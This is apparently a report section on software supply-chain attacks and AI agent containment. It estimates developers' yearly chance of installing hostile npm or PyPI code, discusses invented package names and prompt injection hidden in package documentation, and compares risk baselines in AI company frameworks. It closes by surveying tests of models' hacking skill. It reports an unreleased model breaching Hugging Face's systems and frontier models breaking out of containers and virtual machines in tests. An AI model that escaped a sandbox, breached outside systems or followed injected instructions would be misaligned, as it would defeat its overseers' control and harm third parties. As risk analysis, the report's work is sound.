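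Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that has spread through npm since 2025. ChainDrop, which TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes as a variant, appeared in August 2026. According to a Russian-language news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), installing an infected package ran a script that searched more than 140 file locations for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, the worm released infected versions of the packages that the developer maintained, and so spread to their users. It also wrote itself into the configuration files of Claude Code and two other programming tools so that it would stay on the machine.

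That report counts 2,212 malicious releases across 444 packages, while TechRadar puts the number of packages at more than 1,300. The two billion figure in Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, is the sum of the packages' usual monthly installs, so it again measures popularity rather than infections.

The financial losses from these attacks are largely unknown. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* examined more than 400 incidents from the first seven months of 2026 and found that most organisations do not disclose what a breach cost them. The organisations that do may not be typical.

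### A developer's yearly chance of installing hostile code

Since hijacked packages account for nearly all the exposure, a rough estimate can leave out the rest. The expected number of hostile installs in a year is then

H × F × w ÷ 8,760

where H is the number of hijacks a year that affect packages the developer uses, F is how many times a year the developer installs the newest versions, w is how many hours a hostile version stays available, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. When the result is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one hostile install. For larger values x, the probability is 1 − e^(−x).

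The evidence is strongest for the length of the window. LiteLLM's window lasted about two and a half hours. Telnyx, another Python package that attackers hijacked that month, had a window of 3 hours and 42 minutes. Vanderlee and Carrera report that npm removed hostile versions of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, within three hours. The table uses three hours throughout.

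For H, Databricks found three large waves of hijacks in eleven months, and only a few hijacked packages a month outside them. A JavaScript project with 1,100 dependencies probably includes something from at least one wave, while a Python project with 60 may escape them all. F depends on habits such as using a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency so that new versions aren't installed until someone updates the file. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs had no such restriction and fetched the newest version.

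| Developer | H | F | Yearly chance of a hostile install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, with lock files updated monthly | 0.5 | 12 | 0.2% |
| JavaScript, newest versions about once a week | 1 | 50 | 1.7% |
| JavaScript, newest versions on most working days | 3 | 150 | 14% |

A reasonable range is therefore 0.2% to 14% a year, with about 2% in the middle. H is the weakest assumption, and doubling it nearly doubles the result. Replacing the guesses in the table would require a survey of real projects, matched against the list of hijacked versions.

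Two other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The formula spreads installs evenly over day and night, but developers install packages while they work. If an attack falls within a developer's 2,000 or so working hours a year, the chance of being caught by it is about four times higher. The estimate also assumes a three-hour window, which comes from attacks that someone noticed quickly. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

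A second method gives a similar answer. JFrog reported over 2 million compromised downloads in 2025, about one in every 4.9 million of the downloads Sonatype counted. A JavaScript developer who fetches 1,100 dependencies 50 times a year makes 55,000 downloads, which gives about a 1.1% chance of getting a compromised one. The chance is 0.06% for a Python developer who fetches 60 dependencies equally often. The two companies may count downloads differently, and 2026 has been a worse year. Axios alone could have added 700,000 or more compromised downloads if the same share of its users took the newest version as LiteLLM's did.

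Hostile code may do no damage once installed, because the laptop may hold nothing worth stealing or the malware may fail. If it always caused the $50,000 loss in the earlier laptop example, a 1.7% annual chance of installing it would mean an expected loss of about $850 a year. Many developers accept that risk without calculating it.

### Flaws in legitimate software

Developers also accept risk from honest mistakes in the code they install. Tens of thousands of newly found flaws enter the public record each year, though any one developer uses only some of the affected programs.

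To exploit a flaw, an attacker also has to find a machine with the flawed program and reach it, for example over the network or with a file crafted to trigger the flaw, whereas a malicious package takes effect as soon as the developer installs or runs it. Many flaws in a developer's dependencies are in code that no outsider can reach on a laptop. The number of known flaws therefore can't be added to the estimate above.

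Installing updates quickly fixes known flaws but increases F, the number of chances to pick up a hijacked version. The registries removed the hijacked versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios within hours, so a sensible compromise is to wait briefly before installing ordinary updates and to install urgent security fixes immediately.

### How agents change the figures

An agent raises this risk most directly by installing packages more often. Suppose an agent builds a fresh environment every working day, so that F rises from 50 to 250 for the JavaScript developer in the middle row. The yearly chance of a hostile install then rises from 1.7% to about 8%, even if the agent never makes a mistake. An agent that works from an existing lock file adds much less risk.

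Agents also install packages that nobody has looked at. The developer who discovered the LiteLLM malware had not asked for the library; a plugin in an AI code editor had pulled it in, according to Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a coding agent that helped add a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Korean hackers, to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project. Human review might not have caught either problem, since hijacked packages have familiar names and good reputations. Review is more useful against unfamiliar packages, which make up little of the current exposure.

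Unlike hijacked packages, invented package names are a risk that language models created. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), by Spracklen and colleagues, checked the package names in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models against lists of real packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, notes that 58% of the invented names came up more than once in ten runs. An attacker can therefore predict which names are worth registering.

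Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, producing 199,840 answers. He later checked the package names against the live registries, and counted a name as invented only if it had not existed when the model produced it. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The best new model did no better than the best 2024 model, although the open-weight model had caught up with the commercial ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach the customers of several AI companies.

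Few attackers seem to have taken the opportunity. Someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one, though he did not inspect the contents of 22 others. His list of the 104 shared names had accidentally been public for those six months. Those names were no more likely to be registered than the rest, but the comparison could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware until the registries removed it.

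For another rough estimate from these numbers, suppose an agent chooses 250 packages by name in a year and invents 4% of the names, or ten. If one invented name in 2,282 leads to malware, the yearly chance of installing some is about 0.4%. If all 22 uninspected packages were also hostile, it would be about 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on those packages. It also treats all invented names as equally likely, though attackers would prefer the common ones.

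Churilov's models answered from memory, while a working agent can look a package up. In TrendAI's test of 100 programming tasks, coding agents with web search invented about half as many package names as models alone. Trying to install a name that nobody has registered is harmless in itself, and the agent gets an error message. The problem extends beyond package registries. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular code repositories, and outsiders can register some of the resulting wrong addresses.

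Finally, the text in a package can harm an agent's user. A developer might skim a package's documentation, but an agent reads it in full, and instructions hidden there can work as a prompt injection. How often they succeed depends on how well the model resists them. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a warning from Amazon's security staff that hackers are beginning to probe AI-based coding systems through packages. So far this is a small part of the problem. In the Databricks study, packages that targeted AI developers' credentials never exceeded 4% of the monthly total.

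### Controls that help against both

The easiest control is a cooldown, a setting that makes the package installer ignore anything published in the last few days. PyPI suggests three days as an example, and Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, adopted a three-day default in July 2026. A cooldown would have kept out the hostile versions of LiteLLM and axios, whether a person or an agent requested them. It does nothing against malware that stays hidden for months. It might also have failed against the redirected Trivy labels, which pointed to releases that appeared to be years old. Aqua Security recommends identifying such components by a fingerprint of their contents, which attackers can't redirect.

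Lock files reduce the number of fresh installs, and they suit agents well because a developer can let the agent install whatever the file lists and have it propose any addition for review. But a lock file protects only the developer's own projects. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have allowed a hostile version, so anyone doing a fresh install of one of those packages was exposed.

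Blocking install scripts removes another common route of attack. In the Databricks study, 78% of hijacked versions had a new or altered install script. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs these scripts unless the developer allows them. ChainDrop still spread through an install script the following month, presumably on machines with older versions. Attackers can also do without install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads whose malicious code ran only when a program used the package.

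When these measures fail, keeping credentials out of the sandbox and restricting egress limit the damage from a malicious package, as they do with an agent. But a list of permitted addresses can still let stolen data out, as it can with an agent. If the Trivy malware could not reach its own server, it tried to publish the stolen data from the victim's GitHub account, and most developers' lists would allow GitHub. Keys that expire within minutes help in that case because the thief has little time to use them.

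Sandboxing only the agent doesn't protect a developer who installs packages by hand, or who runs the project in an ordinary terminal after the agent has added a malicious package. Running the whole project in the sandbox, including the developer's own tests and installs, reduces both the ambient risk and the risk from the agent.

A laboratory testing an unreleased model can go further, because it knows in advance which packages most tests need. Vanderlee and Carrera advise organisations to install Python packages from a private, vetted collection instead of the public registry. If the laboratory keeps such a collection on the test machine, the agent can install software without an internet connection, and a hijacked release reaches the laboratory only if its staff copy it in.

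## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A JavaScript developer who already runs a yearly risk of about 2% of installing hostile code may wonder why an agent should face stricter limits than a package. Spelled out, the argument from existing risk goes like this:

1. Developers already run third-party code with their full permissions.
2. It is reasonable for them to accept that risk.
3. An agent adds no more risk than that code does.
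4. Like risks deserve like precautions.
5. So an agent needs no more isolation than a package install.

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk an agent adds to a stated baseline. Laboratories reason similarly when they compare a new model with those their rivals have already released. In both cases, the answer depends on the baseline and on whether the new risk replaces an existing one or adds to it.

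### Tolerated risk and accepted risk

It is largely true that developers run other people's code with full permissions, though many now use lock files or block install scripts.

The claim that accepting this risk is reasonable resembles an older idea in risk policy. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the level of risk society finds acceptable from the level it already tolerates, a method called revealed preferences. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. According to Koessler and colleagues, this is still one of three main ways to set acceptable levels of risk, alongside copying other industries and comparing costs with benefits. For example, some regulators have looked at the risks people take by driving.

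In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues objected that the method assumes people understood the risks and were free to choose, and that it treats existing arrangements as the right ones. The people they surveyed about 30 activities and technologies generally thought the current risks were too high. People may tolerate a risk only because they haven't noticed it or can't avoid it.

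Both explanations are plausible for dependencies. Developers choose few of their packages directly, and they might have taken longer to notice the LiteLLM malware if it hadn't contained a bug. Developers who have never seen an estimate of the risk have hardly decided to accept it. Avoiding the risk entirely would mean writing hundreds of packages by hand, whereas putting an agent in a sandbox takes little effort. A developer could therefore reasonably tolerate the risk from packages and still refuse to run an agent without a sandbox.

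The benefits also matter when choosing a baseline. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity. By that reasoning, the natural comparison for an unsandboxed agent is a sandboxed one, which does nearly the same work, rather than a software package, which does a different job.

### Why existing risk barely changes the value of a sandbox

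Even if the risk from dependencies were entirely reasonable, it would have little effect on whether to isolate an agent. Suppose that dependencies lead to the theft of a laptop's credentials with yearly probability A, and that the agent independently does so with probability p. The probability of at least one theft is

A + (1 − A) × p

A sandbox around the agent doesn't change A. If it lowers p from p(a) to p(b), it lowers the total by

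(1 − A) × [p(a) − p(b)]

In the earlier laptop example, a process sandbox cost $100 a year and cut the chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose those chances cover theft through the agent alone, and a theft costs $50,000. For a developer with no other risks, the sandbox would prevent $750 of expected loss a year. If dependencies added a 1.7% risk of theft, it would prevent $737, and at 14%, the top of the estimated range, $645. The sandbox is worth its $100 cost in every case. Existing risk would change the decision only if thieves were very likely to take the credentials anyway.

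Existing risk is more useful for deciding what to fix first. A developer with a 14% risk from dependencies and a 2% risk from an agent should probably start with lock files and a cooldown on new releases.

### Replacing a risk or adding one

Comparing a new system with an old one makes most sense when the new system replaces the old one. When a new train replaces an old one, for example, the old train's risk disappears. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it will replace, so that the change brings improvement without added risk. Ziosi and colleagues point to a similar rule in European transport, known by its French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

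An agent replaces only part of the existing risk. If it installs packages that the developer would have installed anyway, those installs add no risk. But the project keeps all its dependencies, and the agent adds the risks of prompt injection, misunderstood instructions and invented package names. If the agent were exactly as dangerous as the dependencies, at 1.7% a year, the total would be about 3.4%. If each new tool were accepted because it was no riskier than the dependencies, the total would be about 17% after ten tools.

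Adding up one developer's risks also misses the chance that many developers will have failures at once. Many people use the same model, so a hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others. Suppose 10,000 developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a failure. If the failures are independent, about 100 developers will have one each year. If the failures all depend on one flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that all 10,000 developers will have one at once. The average is the same, but the second pattern could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage, so the average loss on one laptop is not a sufficient measure of the risk. Popular packages carry the same danger, as the LiteLLM and axios attacks showed, so this isn't a reason to treat agents as uniquely risky.

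Some people also never agreed to the risk they face. A developer can accept the risk of losing their own files, but cannot accept risk on behalf of customers who would install a poisoned update. The problem is worse for a laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's use of third-party packages could not have shown that it accepted this risk. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks is therefore a reason not to use a laboratory's tolerance for such packages to justify weak isolation of its tests.

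### The case for isolating dependencies too

If an agent is dangerous enough to need a sandbox and software packages are about as dangerous, consistency could mean sandboxing the packages too, rather than restricting the agent as little as packages are restricted now.

For the laptop, this opposite conclusion is stronger, because the developer has to set up the boundary only once to cover both the agent and the dependencies. Suppose the $100 sandbox also prevented three-quarters of thefts through dependencies, the same share as for the agent. With a 1.7% risk from dependencies and $50,000 at stake, that would prevent about another $640 of expected loss a year, at little extra cost.

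Sandboxing packages on a developer's laptop has limits. Some packages need access to hardware or other programs on the laptop, and the sandbox doesn't protect the servers or customers' computers where the finished software runs. When a package is much harder to isolate than an agent, different precautions can still be proportionate even if the risks are similar.

### Four baselines

The argument about packages uses one baseline, but developers and laboratories can choose others. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two main types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. A company can also compare its model with a particular competitor's, or compare the total risk with an absolute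 limit, though such a limit is not strictly a baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a model. Suppose society has set a limit of 2%, and criminals have a 1% yearly chance of shutting down a power grid without modern AI and a 3% chance with a model that a rival developer has released. A new model would give them a 2.8% chance if it were the only one available, and a 3.2% chance alongside the rival's, because they could combine the two.

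| Baseline | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 2.8% with 1% | The new model adds 1.8 percentage points |
| AI already available | 3.2% with 3% | The new model adds 0.2 points |
| A competitor's model | 2.8% with 3% | The new model is safer by 0.2 points |
| An absolute limit | 3.2% with 2% | The total is 1.2 points too high |

All of these results are correct, because each comparison measures something different. The pre-AI comparison measures how dangerous the model's abilities are, and the post-AI comparison measures what would change if the company released it now. Comparing models one to one doesn't measure total risk. In the example, the new model is safer than its rival but still makes a successful attack more likely.

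Alaga and Chen found that AI developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. They worry most about developers drifting towards post-AI baselines, which could make every new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, share more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

The strongest objection to a pre-AI baseline is that it counts risk a company can no longer prevent. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a similar one may do little good. The pre-AI world also becomes harder to study as AI spreads, because attackers and defenders both change how they work. These are reasons to report risk against both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. A company can use the post-AI figure to judge the effect of one release and the pre-AI figure to see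 how much total risk has changed.

A developer who gives an agent a new permission on a laptop can compare the resulting risk with the risk under last week's settings or with the risk before the agent was installed. Comparing only with last week's settings makes almost any single permission look harmless.

### How small increases compound

If every model is 5% riskier than the one before, each comparison with the previous model shows the same reassuringly small increase, but after n steps the risk is 1.05ⁿ times the original.

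| Steps taken | Increase over the previous step | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

Ten permissions that each raise the risk by "only 5%" raise it by 63% in total, not 50%, because the increases compound. An agent that began with a 2% yearly chance of causing a theft would then have a chance of about 3.3%.

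A limit on total growth from a fixed starting point caps how much risk small steps can add together. If the limit were 10%, the second 5% step would exceed it, since two steps add 10.25%. A stricter limit on each step wouldn't solve the problem, because people could take more, smaller steps. About 49 increases of 1% raise the risk by 63%, as much as ten increases of 5%. It also wouldn't help much if each company applied the per-step limit only to its own releases, because ten companies that each added 5% to the shared risk in a year would together raise it by 63%.

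Percentages can also mislead when the starting risks differ. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they recommend stating increases in absolute terms. A rule that let agents add 5% to existing risk would reward carelessness. If a developer's risk from dependencies was 14%, an agent could add 0.7 percentage points, but if the developer had cut that risk to 0.2%, the agent could add only 0.01 points.

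The strongest objection to the compounding argument is that risk doesn't have to rise at every step. Safeguards improve, and a new model may resist prompt injection better than the old one. A 63% increase in a one-in-a-million risk may also be worth accepting for a large benefit. The arithmetic shows that the total increase isn't necessarily small just because each step is, though it doesn't prove that risk is growing.

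### Clauses about competitors

Some AI companies have said they might relax their safeguards if a rival's were weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed thirteen organisations' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage the most serious risks from their models. It found that at least six organisations referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these passages concern misuse by customers or model theft, but a company could reason the same way about containing its tests.

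If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It would also have to remain stricter than the other developer and provide evidence of this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios, so the clause may have changed.

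Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an absolute limit on risk, with an exception. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". But it wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

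Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current in December 2026, no longer contains that clause or the promise to which it was an exception. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

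The new policy requires Anthropic to explain such reasoning publicly. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. The policy's specific commitments about competitors only strengthen safeguards. For example, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

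Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models". Meta's 2025 framework applies its highest risk threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, Meta's test would apply to neither of two equally dangerous models, since attackers without one could use the other.

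### When a rival's risk reduces one's own

Relaxing a safeguard adds little risk if the people it would have stopped can easily use another model instead. Suppose 100 criminals would use a model to plan attacks if its safeguards allowed it, and a rival's unguarded model is already available. If 90 of them would use the rival's model when blocked, removing the safeguards adds 10 attackers, but if only 50 would, it adds 50.

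Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can estimate such figures. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, though companies often struggle to assess their own models. Criminals would also have to know about the rival's model and find it easy to switch. Some might prefer a better-known model even if it were less capable. Williams and colleagues think that using two models together probably gives criminals some extra help.

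Accidents are different because they don't depend on someone choosing the most convenient model. A weak sandbox at one laboratory does not make an agent's escape from another laboratory's test any less harmful. If each of two laboratories has an independent 1% yearly chance of a harmful escape, the chance of at least one is 1.99%. Escaped agents might also interact and make the damage worse. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

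That makes a competitor baseline much less suitable for containment than for misuse. A laboratory could cite the wide availability of a hacking technique as a reason not to hide it, but not as a reason to give a test agent an open internet connection. Williams and colleagues note a partial exception in virus research, where people sometimes regard the added risk from another laboratory as fairly low if several already study the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI laboratories do not.

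Williams and colleagues also fear that competitor clauses could start a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's conditions are the best answer to this, because they require it to stay safer than the rival and not to raise overall risk meaningfully. The first condition is weak on its own. If a rival's safeguards stopped only 50% of attacks, a company that had been stopping 95% could fall to 51% and still meet it. Most of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI defines a meaningful increase in risk.

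### Shared responsibility for the total

Marginal reasoning also faces a moral objection. People don't usually excuse someone for endangering others because somebody else is doing the same, and when each company uses that excuse, it is harder for all of them to agree to stop. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine, but courts in some countries would hold every operator liable.

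There are also too few leading AI developers for each one's share of the risk to be negligible. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%, and the third developer adds about 8 percentage points. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 99%, and the third adds about 3 points. The third developer adds less in the second case only because the other two have already made disaster very likely, which is a much better argument for stopping all three than for letting the third continue.

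A defender of marginal reasoning could answer that developers are not interchangeable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how people build it, so development should not be treated as a gamble with fixed odds. If a careful developer takes customers from a reckless one, or invents safeguards that others copy, its marginal risk could be negative. This is a serious reply, but the developer needs evidence that it displaces reckless developers rather than adding another source of risk. It also has to count any pressure it puts on others to move faster.

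The reply is even weaker as a defence of poor containment. A company might have to release a model to influence the industry, but it doesn't have to test that model behind a weak boundary. Stronger isolation for a dangerous test may delay a company by days or weeks. That sets it back much less than pausing all development, which is what Anthropic's argument about competition is mainly about.

### Choosing a baseline for containment

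Koessler and colleagues suggest choosing according to the type of risk. Where AI makes an existing danger worse, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer to limit the increase. Where AI creates a new danger, such as an AI system acting on its own against people's wishes, there is no earlier risk to compare it with. They also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline. If every company did so, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A company could reply that ignoring those models would misstate the effect of its own decision, but its expectations may also help bring about their release.

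For containment, this suggests that a developer running an agent on a laptop should use the same laptop without the agent as the baseline. That laptop was already exposed to malware and credential theft, so the useful figure is how much risk the agent adds, in percentage points or dollars. The developer should keep the same baseline when granting the agent new permissions.

An absolute limit on harm to outsiders is more suitable for a laboratory testing a model with reduced refusals. Suppose the laboratory accepts no more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that any of its tests will cause serious harm outside the company. If it runs 50 equally risky tests a year, each can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 50,000. If one test carries more risk, the others must carry less, so small risks can't accumulate unnoticed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Evaluating AI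 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a stated limit makes it visible when a company weakens its standards.

Laboratories cannot yet measure a risk of 1 in 50,000 directly, but they can test whether the model can break the boundary and choose a stronger one if the result is uncertain.

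## Measured capability: what tests of hacking skill show

Whether a boundary holds depends partly on how good the agent inside it is at hacking. Testers measure this skill by giving an agent a target to attack and recording how far it gets. An agent's measured capability is what testers have shown it can do with a stated budget and set of tools. They usually state the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, because capping tokens limits how long the agent can work.

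An agent with the user's own permissions can do harm without any hacking skill. Tests of hacking skill are therefore most useful for choosing among the stronger isolation levels, such as a container or a virtual machine, and for judging how much damage an agent could do on the networks it can reach.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles, such as finding the flaw in one small program. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, keeps its puzzles private so models can't learn the answers in training. Solving a puzzle shows a model has a skill an escape might require, but not that it would know when to use that skill in an unfamiliar system. Puzzles also become less informative once models solve most of them. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best score on Cybench, a public set of puzzles, rose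 from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

Other tests use real software with flaws that are already public. A model may have read about these flaws in training, so success can reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. To address the memory problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. For containment, success against known flaws mainly shows the risk of using out-of-date sandboxes.

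A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The agent has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. Most ranges contain a route planted by the designers, so success shows that an agent can follow a long route, but it doesn't show that the agent could find one in a network whose owners tried to leave none. Ranges measure what an agent could do to a laboratory's internal network if its sandbox failed or was connected to that network. A high score is therefore a reason to restrict outbound connections and remove credentials, as well as to strengthen the boundary around the host.

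The most realistic tests use current products with no planted flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a set that includes phones, routers and databases with their normal defences. Irregular sets the agent's starting position and objective, such as reading a protected file, but doesn't suggest a method. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it could not have obtained otherwise. These tests are the most relevant to containment, because a sandbox is also a real product whose makers tried to leave no way out. But a model that can break into a phone won't necessarily be able to escape a virtual machine. A laboratory learns most by testing the sandbox it intends to use, with the same version and settings.

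In tests, frontier models have broken out of common containers and virtual machines. A lab therefore can't rely on either without evidence about the particular model and configuration.

### Seven models on two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, called ranges. The first is a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. The second is an industrial control system, the kind of computer network that runs physical machinery, and it takes seven steps.

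With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

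A bigger budget also helped. AISI found that performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, or

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b differ between models. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. If an agent that averaged 9.8 steps gained the full 59%, it would average about 15.6. The person running the agent needs no extra expertise to get this improvement, only the money to let it run for longer. A laboratory that tests an agent with 10 million tokens and then lets it work with 100 million has therefore tested a weaker agent than the one it uses.

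A model has now completed the industrial range, which in February 2026 still appeared to be beyond current models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the company range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10.

A 30% success rate is more serious than it may sound, because an agent can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

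The Mythos Preview results came from a newer checkpoint, a saved version of a model that its developer is still improving. An earlier checkpoint had not completed the industrial range. When a laboratory tests an unreleased model, a result for one checkpoint may therefore not apply to a later one, even if the model's name is the same.

Both ranges are easier than a well-defended network. The agent starts with access to one machine, and AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that completes a range may still get caught on a monitored network.

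### How quickly hacking skill is growing

AISI measures progress over time using time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would need to solve each puzzle in a set, then finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

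If the time horizon is h now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

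AISI can no longer measure the best models well with this set of tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its true horizon could be anywhere above the top of the scale. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. But the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any one model, because leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

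Two other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, a broader skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement supports the estimates, but they are not fully independent, because all three studies measure difficulty by how long people take, and people and models find different things hard.

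A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps in particular skills. Irregular sorts its private puzzles by difficulty, and the hard ones require expert-level research, such as combining several flaws into one working attack. The best models scored near zero on these until mid-2025, but about 60% by late that year. Irregular attributes the rise to both better models and better scaffolding, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. A laboratory that still relied on the spring results that winter would have underestimated what the best models could do.

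At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows to about 2.4 times its length in six months, so a laboratory needs to repeat its tests for each new model. Developers who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, get the same abilities somewhat later. AISI found in 2025 that these models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. It cautions that these results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview.

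### A network with no planted route

In late 2025, Irregular thought models could solve well-defined puzzles but not carry out a whole intrusion alone. The models lost track of long plans, forgot what they had learned about a network, and failed to change course when an approach didn't work. Irregular warned against treating these weaknesses as permanent. Some remained in June 2026, when *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on realistic networks. Results varied a lot from run to run, and long attacks after the first break-in were still difficult.

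AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected to stay difficult for some time. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had gone through a security design review and contained no intentional route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

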